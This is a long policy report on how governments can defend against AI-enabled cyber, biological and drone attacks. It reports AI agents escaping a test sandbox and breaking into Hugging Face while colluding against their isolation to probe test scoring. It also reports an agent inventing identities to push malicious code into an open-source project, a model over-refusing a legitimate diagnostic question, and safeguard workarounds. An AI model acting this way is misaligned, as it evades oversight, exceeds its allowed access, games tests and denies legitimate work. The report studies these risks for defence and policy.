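Britain has relied heavily on persuasion. In 2026 ministers asked more than 180 of the largest companies to sign a voluntary pledge, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks*. Companies that sign must make security a board responsibility, join the Early Warning service and require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security. The number of certificates rose almost 20 per cent in the past year. But ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports from the government's annual survey that only 25 per cent of businesses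 have a formal plan for responding to an incident. That figure exaggerates the danger to infrastructure because it includes many tiny firms that may not need a plan, but it does show how slowly advice spreads.

The law differs widely:

| | Operators of essential services | Makers of software and devices |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The NIS2 directive sets security duties in 18 sectors and requires a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers have had to report exploited flaws within 24 hours since September 2026. Full security duties begin in December 2027 |
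| UK | Regulations from 2018 cover energy, transport, water, health and some digital services. A bill to extend them is not yet law | Basic rules cover consumer devices. The government will consult on liability in 2027 |
| US | No general law. Some sectors, including the electricity grid and pipelines, have binding rules | No general duty, though new medical devices must meet security requirements |

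Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend cyber security regulation to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT, and give ministers emergency powers. The version introduced in November 2025 left out central government departments, including the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers promised to hold departments to similar standards through the Cyber Action Plan. Exempting departments makes some sense, because fining them would only move public money around. But a department that misses its targets would then answer mainly to other parts of the same government, which has a poor record of replacing old systems. The EU's directive covers central government, but member states can decide whether to fine public bodies and whether to include local councils.

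In the United States, legal challenges can block even modest requirements. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cyber security when they inspected public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry groups, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and would burden small suppliers. An appeals court suspended the rule, and the agency withdrew it that October. Congress could pass a law to settle whether the agency has this authority, but small suppliers would still need money to comply.

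Opponents of mandatory rules also argue that companies will focus on satisfying inspectors instead of stopping attackers, and that written rules go out of date. The second point is stronger now that assumptions about AI can become outdated within months. Lawmakers can partly avoid both problems by requiring results, such as restoring a service within a day, and letting the company choose the method. An inspector can then test whether the company can achieve them. Rules can also overlap, so a company that operates in several sectors may have to report the same attack to several regulators while still fighting the intruder. Experts told the GAO that fragmented regulation was a key challenge, and one of the office's options is to harmonise the requirements.

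Liability, by contrast, makes a company pay after harm has occurred. Without it, a software maker can sell a carelessly made product and leave thousands of customers to deal with the flaws. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker, including when the maker failed to provide a security update. A hospital that only loses money cannot claim under these rules, which also exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption protects projects like PHP, whose few developers could not afford such claims, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells remains liable for that product.

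The case for binding rules is strongest where customers cannot switch suppliers and an outage could kill people, as with water, electricity and hospitals. It is weaker for a small shop, which can probably do enough by installing updates automatically and using passkeys. The evidence does not yet show how much any of these laws reduces successful attacks, partly because the European ones are new.

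### An attack of unknown origin

Even a well-prepared government may not know who is attacking it. In 2025 RAND examined this problem in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They had to respond to a major cyber attack on the United States without knowing whether a foreign state, some other group or an AI system acting without instruction was behind it.

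The players struggled to choose a response because the right one depended on whether the attack came from a foreign government or from an AI system acting on its own. A threat of retaliation might stop a foreign government but would have no effect on an AI system that no government controlled. If an AI system was spreading by itself, the United States might need China's help to shut down computers there, which would be difficult to request while officials still suspected China of the attack. The players also lacked ready ways to find such a system and remove it from every computer it had reached.

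RAND concluded that governments should prepare before a crisis, with faster technical analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure and agreed channels for talking to other countries. It relied on one invented scenario, which cannot show how likely such an attack is, and real officials would have had intelligence that the players did not. But the players' uncertainty about the attacker was realistic, since Britain had still not named the DWP's attackers a week after the event. Institutions can isolate computers and restore services without knowing who the attacker is, but they need to know this to stop an AI system at its source, and the records that could identify it may belong to the company that runs the model.

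## Can a state defend itself with AI that private companies control?

A government that depends on AI it does not own needs more than the company's records. Officials also want to see dangerous capabilities before the public does, use the best models for their own defence, hear quickly when something goes wrong, and influence who gets a new model and when. In Britain and the United States, AI companies provide most of this voluntarily. A state can defend itself on these terms as long as the companies cooperate and the US government lets them, but each of those conditions failed at least once in 2026.

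### What Britain and the United States get now

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test their main new models before release. No law requires this, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) explains. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called this access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

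The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration has since renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. CIO Dive reports that it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and can test models before and after release. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the center's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

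President Trump added a second route in an executive order of 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a framework under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before wider release. Tech Policy Press notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, and officials may keep the test for inclusion secret. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework either. Secrecy may stop attackers from learning what the government can detect, but it also leaves smaller AI companies unsure whether the framework covers them.

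The framework gives officials less warning than it could. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it leaves out open-weight models, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government therefore gets about a month's notice of a product whose capabilities the company's own staff may have been using for much longer.

Defenders' access also depends on agreement with the companies. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has been trying out frontier models on real government defences because tests in simulated networks have limits. The Telegraph India reports that in June OpenAI expanded a scheme to give governments "trusted access" to its latest cyber models. But a department may struggle to use the models it gets. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues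 that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

Incident reporting is the weakest part of the British arrangement. In March a member of Parliament asked how AISI received systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described close collaboration with developers but did not mention any duty to report. In November the prime minister called on developers to report incidents quickly, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours, but it would not require a developer to report a model that misbehaves in a test.

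| What a government needs | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Early sight of capabilities | AISI tests models before release. Voluntary | The US centre's agreements and a review of up to 30 days. Voluntary |
| Access for its own defenders | By agreement with each company. Voluntary | Early access for "trusted partners". Voluntary |
| Incident reports from developers | The government asks for them. Voluntary | No general federal duty. A California law requires reports of some incidents within 15 days |
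| Influence over release | Advice. Voluntary | Advice, but the government used export controls to compel one company in June 2026 |

When a government gets early access to an AI model, others do not always get an early warning. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and gave the prime minister the results before publishing them. Hospitals and companies learned of the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had put the model on sale.

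### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found so many zero-days, but did not offer it to the public. Instead, a programme called Project Glasswing gave the model to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 others that build or maintain important software.

The idea is that defenders can find flaws, write patches and distribute them before attackers have an equally good model. The benefit depends on how long each step takes. If defenders need *P* months to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair, and attackers get a similar model *G* months after the defenders do, the time for which attackers can use the flaw is

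*P* − *G*,

or zero if *G* is larger. Suppose the head start is six months. A browser maker that takes two months to find and repair its flaws, and one more to update nearly all its users, finishes with three months to spare. A hospital that takes two years to replace an old system is exposed for 18 months.

A head start also produces a rush of patches for attackers to study. The research group Epoch AI tested this risk with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker without Mythos Preview could therefore wait for the people who had it to publish fixes, then build exploits from them.

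Anthropic also had to decide which defenders would get the model. It chose companies whose software runs on billions of devices, which was sensible because one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects people everywhere. But this did less for organisations that write their own software, such as a tax office, unless they also got the model.

### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends when somebody releases an equally good open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

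Epoch AI's estimate, published on 16 October, is six to seven months. It is based on different tests and the newer GLM-5.3, so the two results support each other fairly well. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper to use. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

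Adding a lag of four to seven months to April 2026 gives a date between August and November, so the head start from Mythos Preview may already be over. AISI warned against relying on this calculation because it measured the lag with models released before the big improvement in April, and open-weight developers may take longer to reproduce that improvement. Only the closed models passed Hacktron's test with the PHP exploit, which gives some support to AISI's warning. Haigh's forecast that open-weight models will catch up with the newest closed models during 2027 is consistent with both estimates of the lag.

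Large organisations take years to replace old systems. In 2019 the US GAO identified the ten critical federal systems that most needed modernising, some of them decades old. By early 2025 agencies had finished work on three. Britain's NCSC gave organisations ten years to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. No plausible head start would last that long. A six-month head start is enough to install patches and shield old systems, so a government should do those first.

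### The June order

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model for the first time. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the more powerful Mythos 5 to selected users. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

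Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that trace the order to a US company that had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround could have let users find zero-days and write exploits.

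On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with extra cyber safeguards, which Anthropic added after talks with officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Newsday reports that Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved.

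The order may have prevented some attacks, and the product was better protected by the end. But for two weeks it also took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders the government most wanted to have it. The order came ten days after an executive order that promised voluntary cooperation.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown, a law firm, explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export if the supplier did not hand over the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown accepts that there was evidence for the department's fear of foreign military intelligence services,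 but says a licence rule for every foreigner in every country had no precedent.

The order formally applied to Britain's cyber defenders as much as to China's. Within days of the order, the United States joined Britain in the Five Eyes warning about AI-enabled attacks. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so Britain evidently had access by then, though it had no legal right to that access.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

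The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed how the military could use a model it was already paying for. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The law provides this label for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems.

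The government issued two designations under different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

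The Pentagon has a serious point that a commander cannot plan an operation around software that its maker might change or withdraw halfway through. But that risk applies to almost any company that updates or hosts its own model, not just Anthropic. The military could deal with it by running a fixed copy on its own computers or by buying from someone else. Anthropic can reasonably refuse to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous. The label went further than ending a contract, because it treated the company as a danger to other people's systems. Three months later, another part of the government approved Anthropic's most powerful model for defending American infrastructure.

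### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The company had been testing how well the agents could hack. They used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then combined several vulnerabilities to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

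METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that many agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated and worked together on the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

It is unclear whether officials in Washington or London heard about the attack before the public did. Two days after it became public, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill would also let the department order companies to slow or shut down a system.

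The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model. California's reporting law has a similar gap, because it mostly concerns incidents that kill or injure people. A useful rule would have to cover what models do inside the company, because the newest models are there.

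Soon afterwards, the British government must have been the first to know of an incident, because its own test went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards to see what the models could do. According to an NCSC statement, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse responded in August that detecting such behaviour afterwards "will not be enough", a warning that applies to government testers as well as companies.

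California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court has not decided whether this is true. A lawsuit comes too late to warn anyone, but it can force a company to hand over documents that may eventually show who knew what and when.

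### Should governments build, test or buy?

A government that trained its own frontier model would not have to rely on a company. It could see each capability as it emerged and decide who used it. Almost no state could afford this, and a state laboratory would also have to compete with AI companies for engineers.

Governments can get some of the same independence by running an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI notes that nobody else can then change or withdraw the model, and that private data stays on those computers. The model would be several months behind the best models, which matters little for sorting alerts but a lot for finding flaws before an attacker does. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese. A bill in Congress would ban Chinese models from US government devices, and the US centre tests foreign models for hidden backdoors.

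Supporters of compulsory testing argue that national security should not depend on a company's goodwill. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA powerful models and details of their training before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to examine each model, which could be extended by another 30, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations. Gottheimer says private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government.

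The main objection to compulsory tests is that they would slow down useful products and could not cover open-weight models released abroad. The delay need not hurt defenders if vetted ones can use the model during the review, and it might even lengthen their head start. Staffing is a harder problem, because the bill would let a company release its model if the government missed the deadline, so an agency with too few testers would approve models by default. But a law with published deadlines would be more predictable than an unpublished letter that takes effect the same day.

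A government could also leave most of this to the companies, which lose customers and face lawsuits when their models do harm. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways.

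Voluntary cooperation has achieved a good deal. AISI gained its access without a law, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without an order. But cooperation is least certain when it would do the most harm to a company's business, for example if a test finds a serious problem the week before a rival's launch. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do, which is a reason not to let each company judge its own models.

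Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a dispute with one of them. Suppose it uses three companies, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unavailable at a critical moment. The chance that all three are unavailable is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that the US government restricts all three at once, the chance of losing all three rises to about one in 50. Several contracts would therefore remove most of the danger the Pentagon saw in Anthropic, but three American suppliers would protect a foreign government much less than they appear to. An open-weight model running on that government's own computers would be a better backup.

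Neither the United States nor Britain has settled on compulsory rules. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but Trump can veto their bills. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promises to "legislate wherever necessary" but does not commit Britain to compulsory testing.

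### States without a leading AI company

Most governments have much less influence than Britain, which can offer AISI's expertise and is home to Google DeepMind, though DeepMind is owned by an American company. It is unclear whether the US framework allows any foreign government to be a trusted partner. A country without that status may not learn about a dangerous model until the day it is released.

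The European Union uses access to its market to influence AI companies. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models there to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Companies accept this because they want European customers, although they could also delay a release in Europe. A small country acting alone could not expect companies to accept the same requirements.

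Influence (2026) reports that the Tony Blair Institute advises middle powers to build on open-source AI instead of creating their own frontier models. American restrictions may also push them toward open models. Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research told The Telegraph India that the more the United States restricts its frontier models, the more the industry will turn to open-weight models from abroad. If so, an order like June's could weaken the influence it relies on.

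Smaller states could also share testing. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI safety rules in Manchester in November 2027. Shared test results would help a country that cannot afford its own institute, but they would not give its defenders access to the models.

A country without access to a model still benefits when others get early access, because it can install the patches that Apple, Microsoft and open-source developers produce. But nobody abroad is likely to check software that only that country uses, such as the program that calculates its pensions. To check that software, the country needs a model it can run itself, or a foreign company that is willing and allowed to sell it one.

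## What would defence against AI-enabled biological and drone attacks require?

A country that has no AI models of its own can still install patches that others have written, because copying software costs almost nothing. But every vaccine, mask and interceptor missile must be manufactured and delivered, so a government that runs short in an emergency may wait months or years for more. Some biological defences are software, such as the programs that check orders for dangerous DNA. If an attacker gets past them, however, a government has to rely on its existing supplies and whatever its factories can add.

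### How much does AI help a novice?

In 2025, AI companies could not rule out that AI could help novices. Researchers have tested whether it does, and the results differed between laboratory work and computer work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on virus research. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

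That is four people against five, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group did get further through most of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by about 40 per cent, but their range is from a 26 per cent reduction to a 162 per cent increase.

AI helped much more when the work could be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where the two groups could be compared.

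The laboratory result may already be out of date. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the trial's records and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice about a step that needed no laboratory skill (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned one task correctly and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) could carry it out. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate among people with such a plan may have been as high as 41 per cent. Models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a bigger effect, though better advice on one step does not show that a novice could complete all of them.

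Specialists can do far more. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers were experts with a good laboratory. Governments have enough evidence to recognise this kind of threat, but not enough to estimate how likely an attack is.

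### Safeguards on models

Hindustan Times reports that RAND thinks no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI. RAND recommends several layers of safeguards, beginning with limits on access to the models.

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters to detect them. These safeguards also block some legitimate work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher asked six AI models about a method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert rated two of the open-weight models' answers above Opus 5's. This was a single question, but it shows how a false alarm can push an honest scientist towards a model that nobody supervises.

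A malicious user can make the same switch, so safeguards on closed models lose much of their value as open-weight models catch up.

### Screening orders for DNA

A pathogen designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it. Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialist companies, so defenders have a chance to intervene whichever AI model the customer used. Jason Gammack, who runs one of these companies, explains the usual procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

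AI can weaken this check by redesigning a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann and his colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, tested this danger on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used AI to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through the screening software that suppliers use, which missed thousands of them.

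The team then worked with the software's makers to update it. According to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the sequences, caught or missed, would have been harmful.

The process was much like patching a zero-day software vulnerability. The researchers found the flaw before any known attacker did, kept the details quiet while they worked on a fix, and sent it to suppliers as an update. But the software still depends on some resemblance to a known threat. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting harmful proteins nobody has yet created would be a significant challenge.

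The update also protects people only if suppliers screen their orders, and in December 2026 most of the law on this is unfinished:

| | Is screening legally required? | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| US | Not of every supplier. A policy of 5 November 2026 makes it a condition of federal life sciences funding, fully in force from October 2027 | A Senate bill would require all suppliers to screen |
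| UK | No. The guidance of October 2024 is voluntary | Ministers are considering a law |
| EU | Not across the EU. National rules differ or do not exist | The proposed Biotech Act would require it |

The American policy is the strictest of these. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the security non-profit NTI, explains that federally funded researchers must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that NIST has tested, and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory, which must refuse any job the screening software has not approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

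A company or individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that does no checks. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone might split an order among several suppliers. It also reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. NIST has to do most of the work but has no guaranteed funding for it.

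Britain was the second country to publish screening guidance, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), but by August ministers were still considering whether to make it law. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed at the end of 2025, would introduce screening and reporting duties, including for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Austrian legislators were still debating the proposal in October, as OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports.

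Partial screening protects less than the share of suppliers covered suggests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out a funder's goal that more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen by 2030. If that goal were met, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a check at least four times out of five, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid checks entirely. The funder therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

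The case for a legal duty to screen is strong, because a supplier that screens bears the cost and may lose orders to one that does not. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an estimate that screening in Britain brings £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. That figure must rest on a guess about the chance of a very rare disaster, so the true return could be far higher or lower. A single country's law has limited reach, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

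### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

If prevention fails, early detection leaves a health service with far fewer cases to deal with. When infections double every week, a service that notices an outbreak three weeks earlier has one-eighth as many. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. Both methods can detect a disease whether it came from an animal, an accident or an attacker.

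Vaccines take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. Governments and vaccine funders have since set a goal of 100 days. Suppose that 100 people are infected at the start and that infections double every seven days. By day 100 the number would be

100 × 2^(100/7) ≈ 2 million.

If masks, better ventilation and fewer meetings slowed the doubling time to 14 days, it would be

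100 × 2^(100/14) ≈ 14,000.

Even a vaccine that met the goal would come too late without something to slow the disease first. Protective equipment can do that, and it works against many diseases, so officials can buy it without forecasting which one will come. They often do not buy enough. In March 2020 the US health department said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that the country would need in a severe pandemic. Reusable respirators would reduce the number needed, but staff have to be fitted and trained before the emergency.

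### Who pays for vaccines?

The United States has cut its support for mRNA vaccines, the type that is quickest to redesign. In August 2025 the health department began closing 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It had already cancelled more than $700 million promised to Moderna, whose mRNA work DARPA had backed, for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza.

The department said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the nose and throat, and it put $500 million into vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses. The COVID-19 vaccines did not prevent infection for long, but they greatly reduced severe illness and death, which would matter most in a deliberate epidemic. Makers of mRNA vaccines also need only a virus's genetic sequence to start work, while makers of inactivated vaccines must grow the virus in bulk. The new programme may produce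 useful vaccines, but it does not replace the ability to start work that quickly.

Britain is spending more, though mostly on AI. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports a £165 million programme, with £100 million for a laboratory that will apply AI to biological defence and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the laboratory's total at up to £300 million, but that includes up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in credits for using their models.

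The laboratory may well shorten the search for a vaccine. But credits cannot buy masks or a vaccine factory, and AI does little to shorten the time a trial needs to show that a vaccine is safe. Gronvall similarly considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccine research and for preparing hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

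### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases

Drones show how an ordinary product can become a weapon. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that companies developed small four-rotor drones for hobbyists and aerial photographers. In Ukraine, soldiers used them to watch the enemy, direct artillery and drop grenades, which gave small units something like an air force of their own.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. It had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. The cabin roofs opened by remote control near the bases. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those.

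Human pilots seem to have done most of the flying. They controlled the drones from Ukraine through Russian mobile phone networks, with the help of open-source autopilot software. The security service said that if a drone lost its connection, AI could take over and follow a planned route to the target. Ukrainians had reportedly used old Soviet aircraft in a museum to train the AI to recognise the bombers' weak points. The service has not shown how many drones used this backup, and the attack would probably have worked without it.

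The surprise came from a new use of known tools. Russia had recognised part of the danger, and its crews had laid car tyres on the wings of some bombers, apparently to confuse weapons that identify an aircraft by its shape. But Russia relied on distance to protect its more remote bases, and many of the aircraft stood in the open. Solid shelters would have helped protect them wherever the drones came from. Less than two weeks later, Israel attacked air defences in Iran with drones it had smuggled into the country.

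### What it costs to stop a drone

The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that one of Russia's long-range Shahed drones cost about $35,000. A Patriot missile, which can shoot one down, costs the US Army about $4 million. Ukraine has developed small interceptor drones that cost roughly $3,000. If an interceptor costs *I* and hits with probability *p*, and the attacking drone costs *A*, the defender spends

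*I* / (*p* × *A*)

for each dollar the attacker loses. For a Patriot that never misses, this is about $114. For an interceptor drone that hits half the time, it is about 17 cents.

Firing a $4 million Patriot missile at a drone may still be worthwhile if the drone would do $20 million of damage to a power station. But defenders run out of missiles. Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025, while Lockheed Martin delivered only about 620 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in all of 2025. The company plans to increase production to 2,000 a year, but expects this to take about seven years.

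Defending with interceptor drones also costs more than the drones themselves, because they need radar or other sensors to find the target and a trained crew within range. Ukraine has kept some of its sensors cheap by installing thousands of microphones that detect drone engines, at around $500 each. But Ukraine expects attacks every night, whereas a country at peace would have to pay for crews who might wait years for one.

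Onboard AI shifts the balance of costs in the attacker's favour, mainly by defeating radio jamming. Jamming is the cheapest defence because defenders can reuse a jammer at almost no cost. CSIS also reported that AI guidance in the last part of the flight raised the hit rate of small front-line drones from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

Suppose a small drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls to $800. Defenders can put the same guidance into their interceptors, so AI won't necessarily favour the attacker in the end. But defenders have to place interceptors near everything worth attacking, because an attacker can choose any one target.

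### Task forces and drone walls

In August 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the US Army to set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which brings together the Pentagon's work on countering small drones and is supposed to coordinate it with other departments. The task force replaced an office that coordinated the armed services but had less power to buy equipment. Its director reports to the deputy secretary of defence and can approve up to $50 million for a single project. But the task force cannot by itself protect the thousands of power stations and stadiums that the military does not own.

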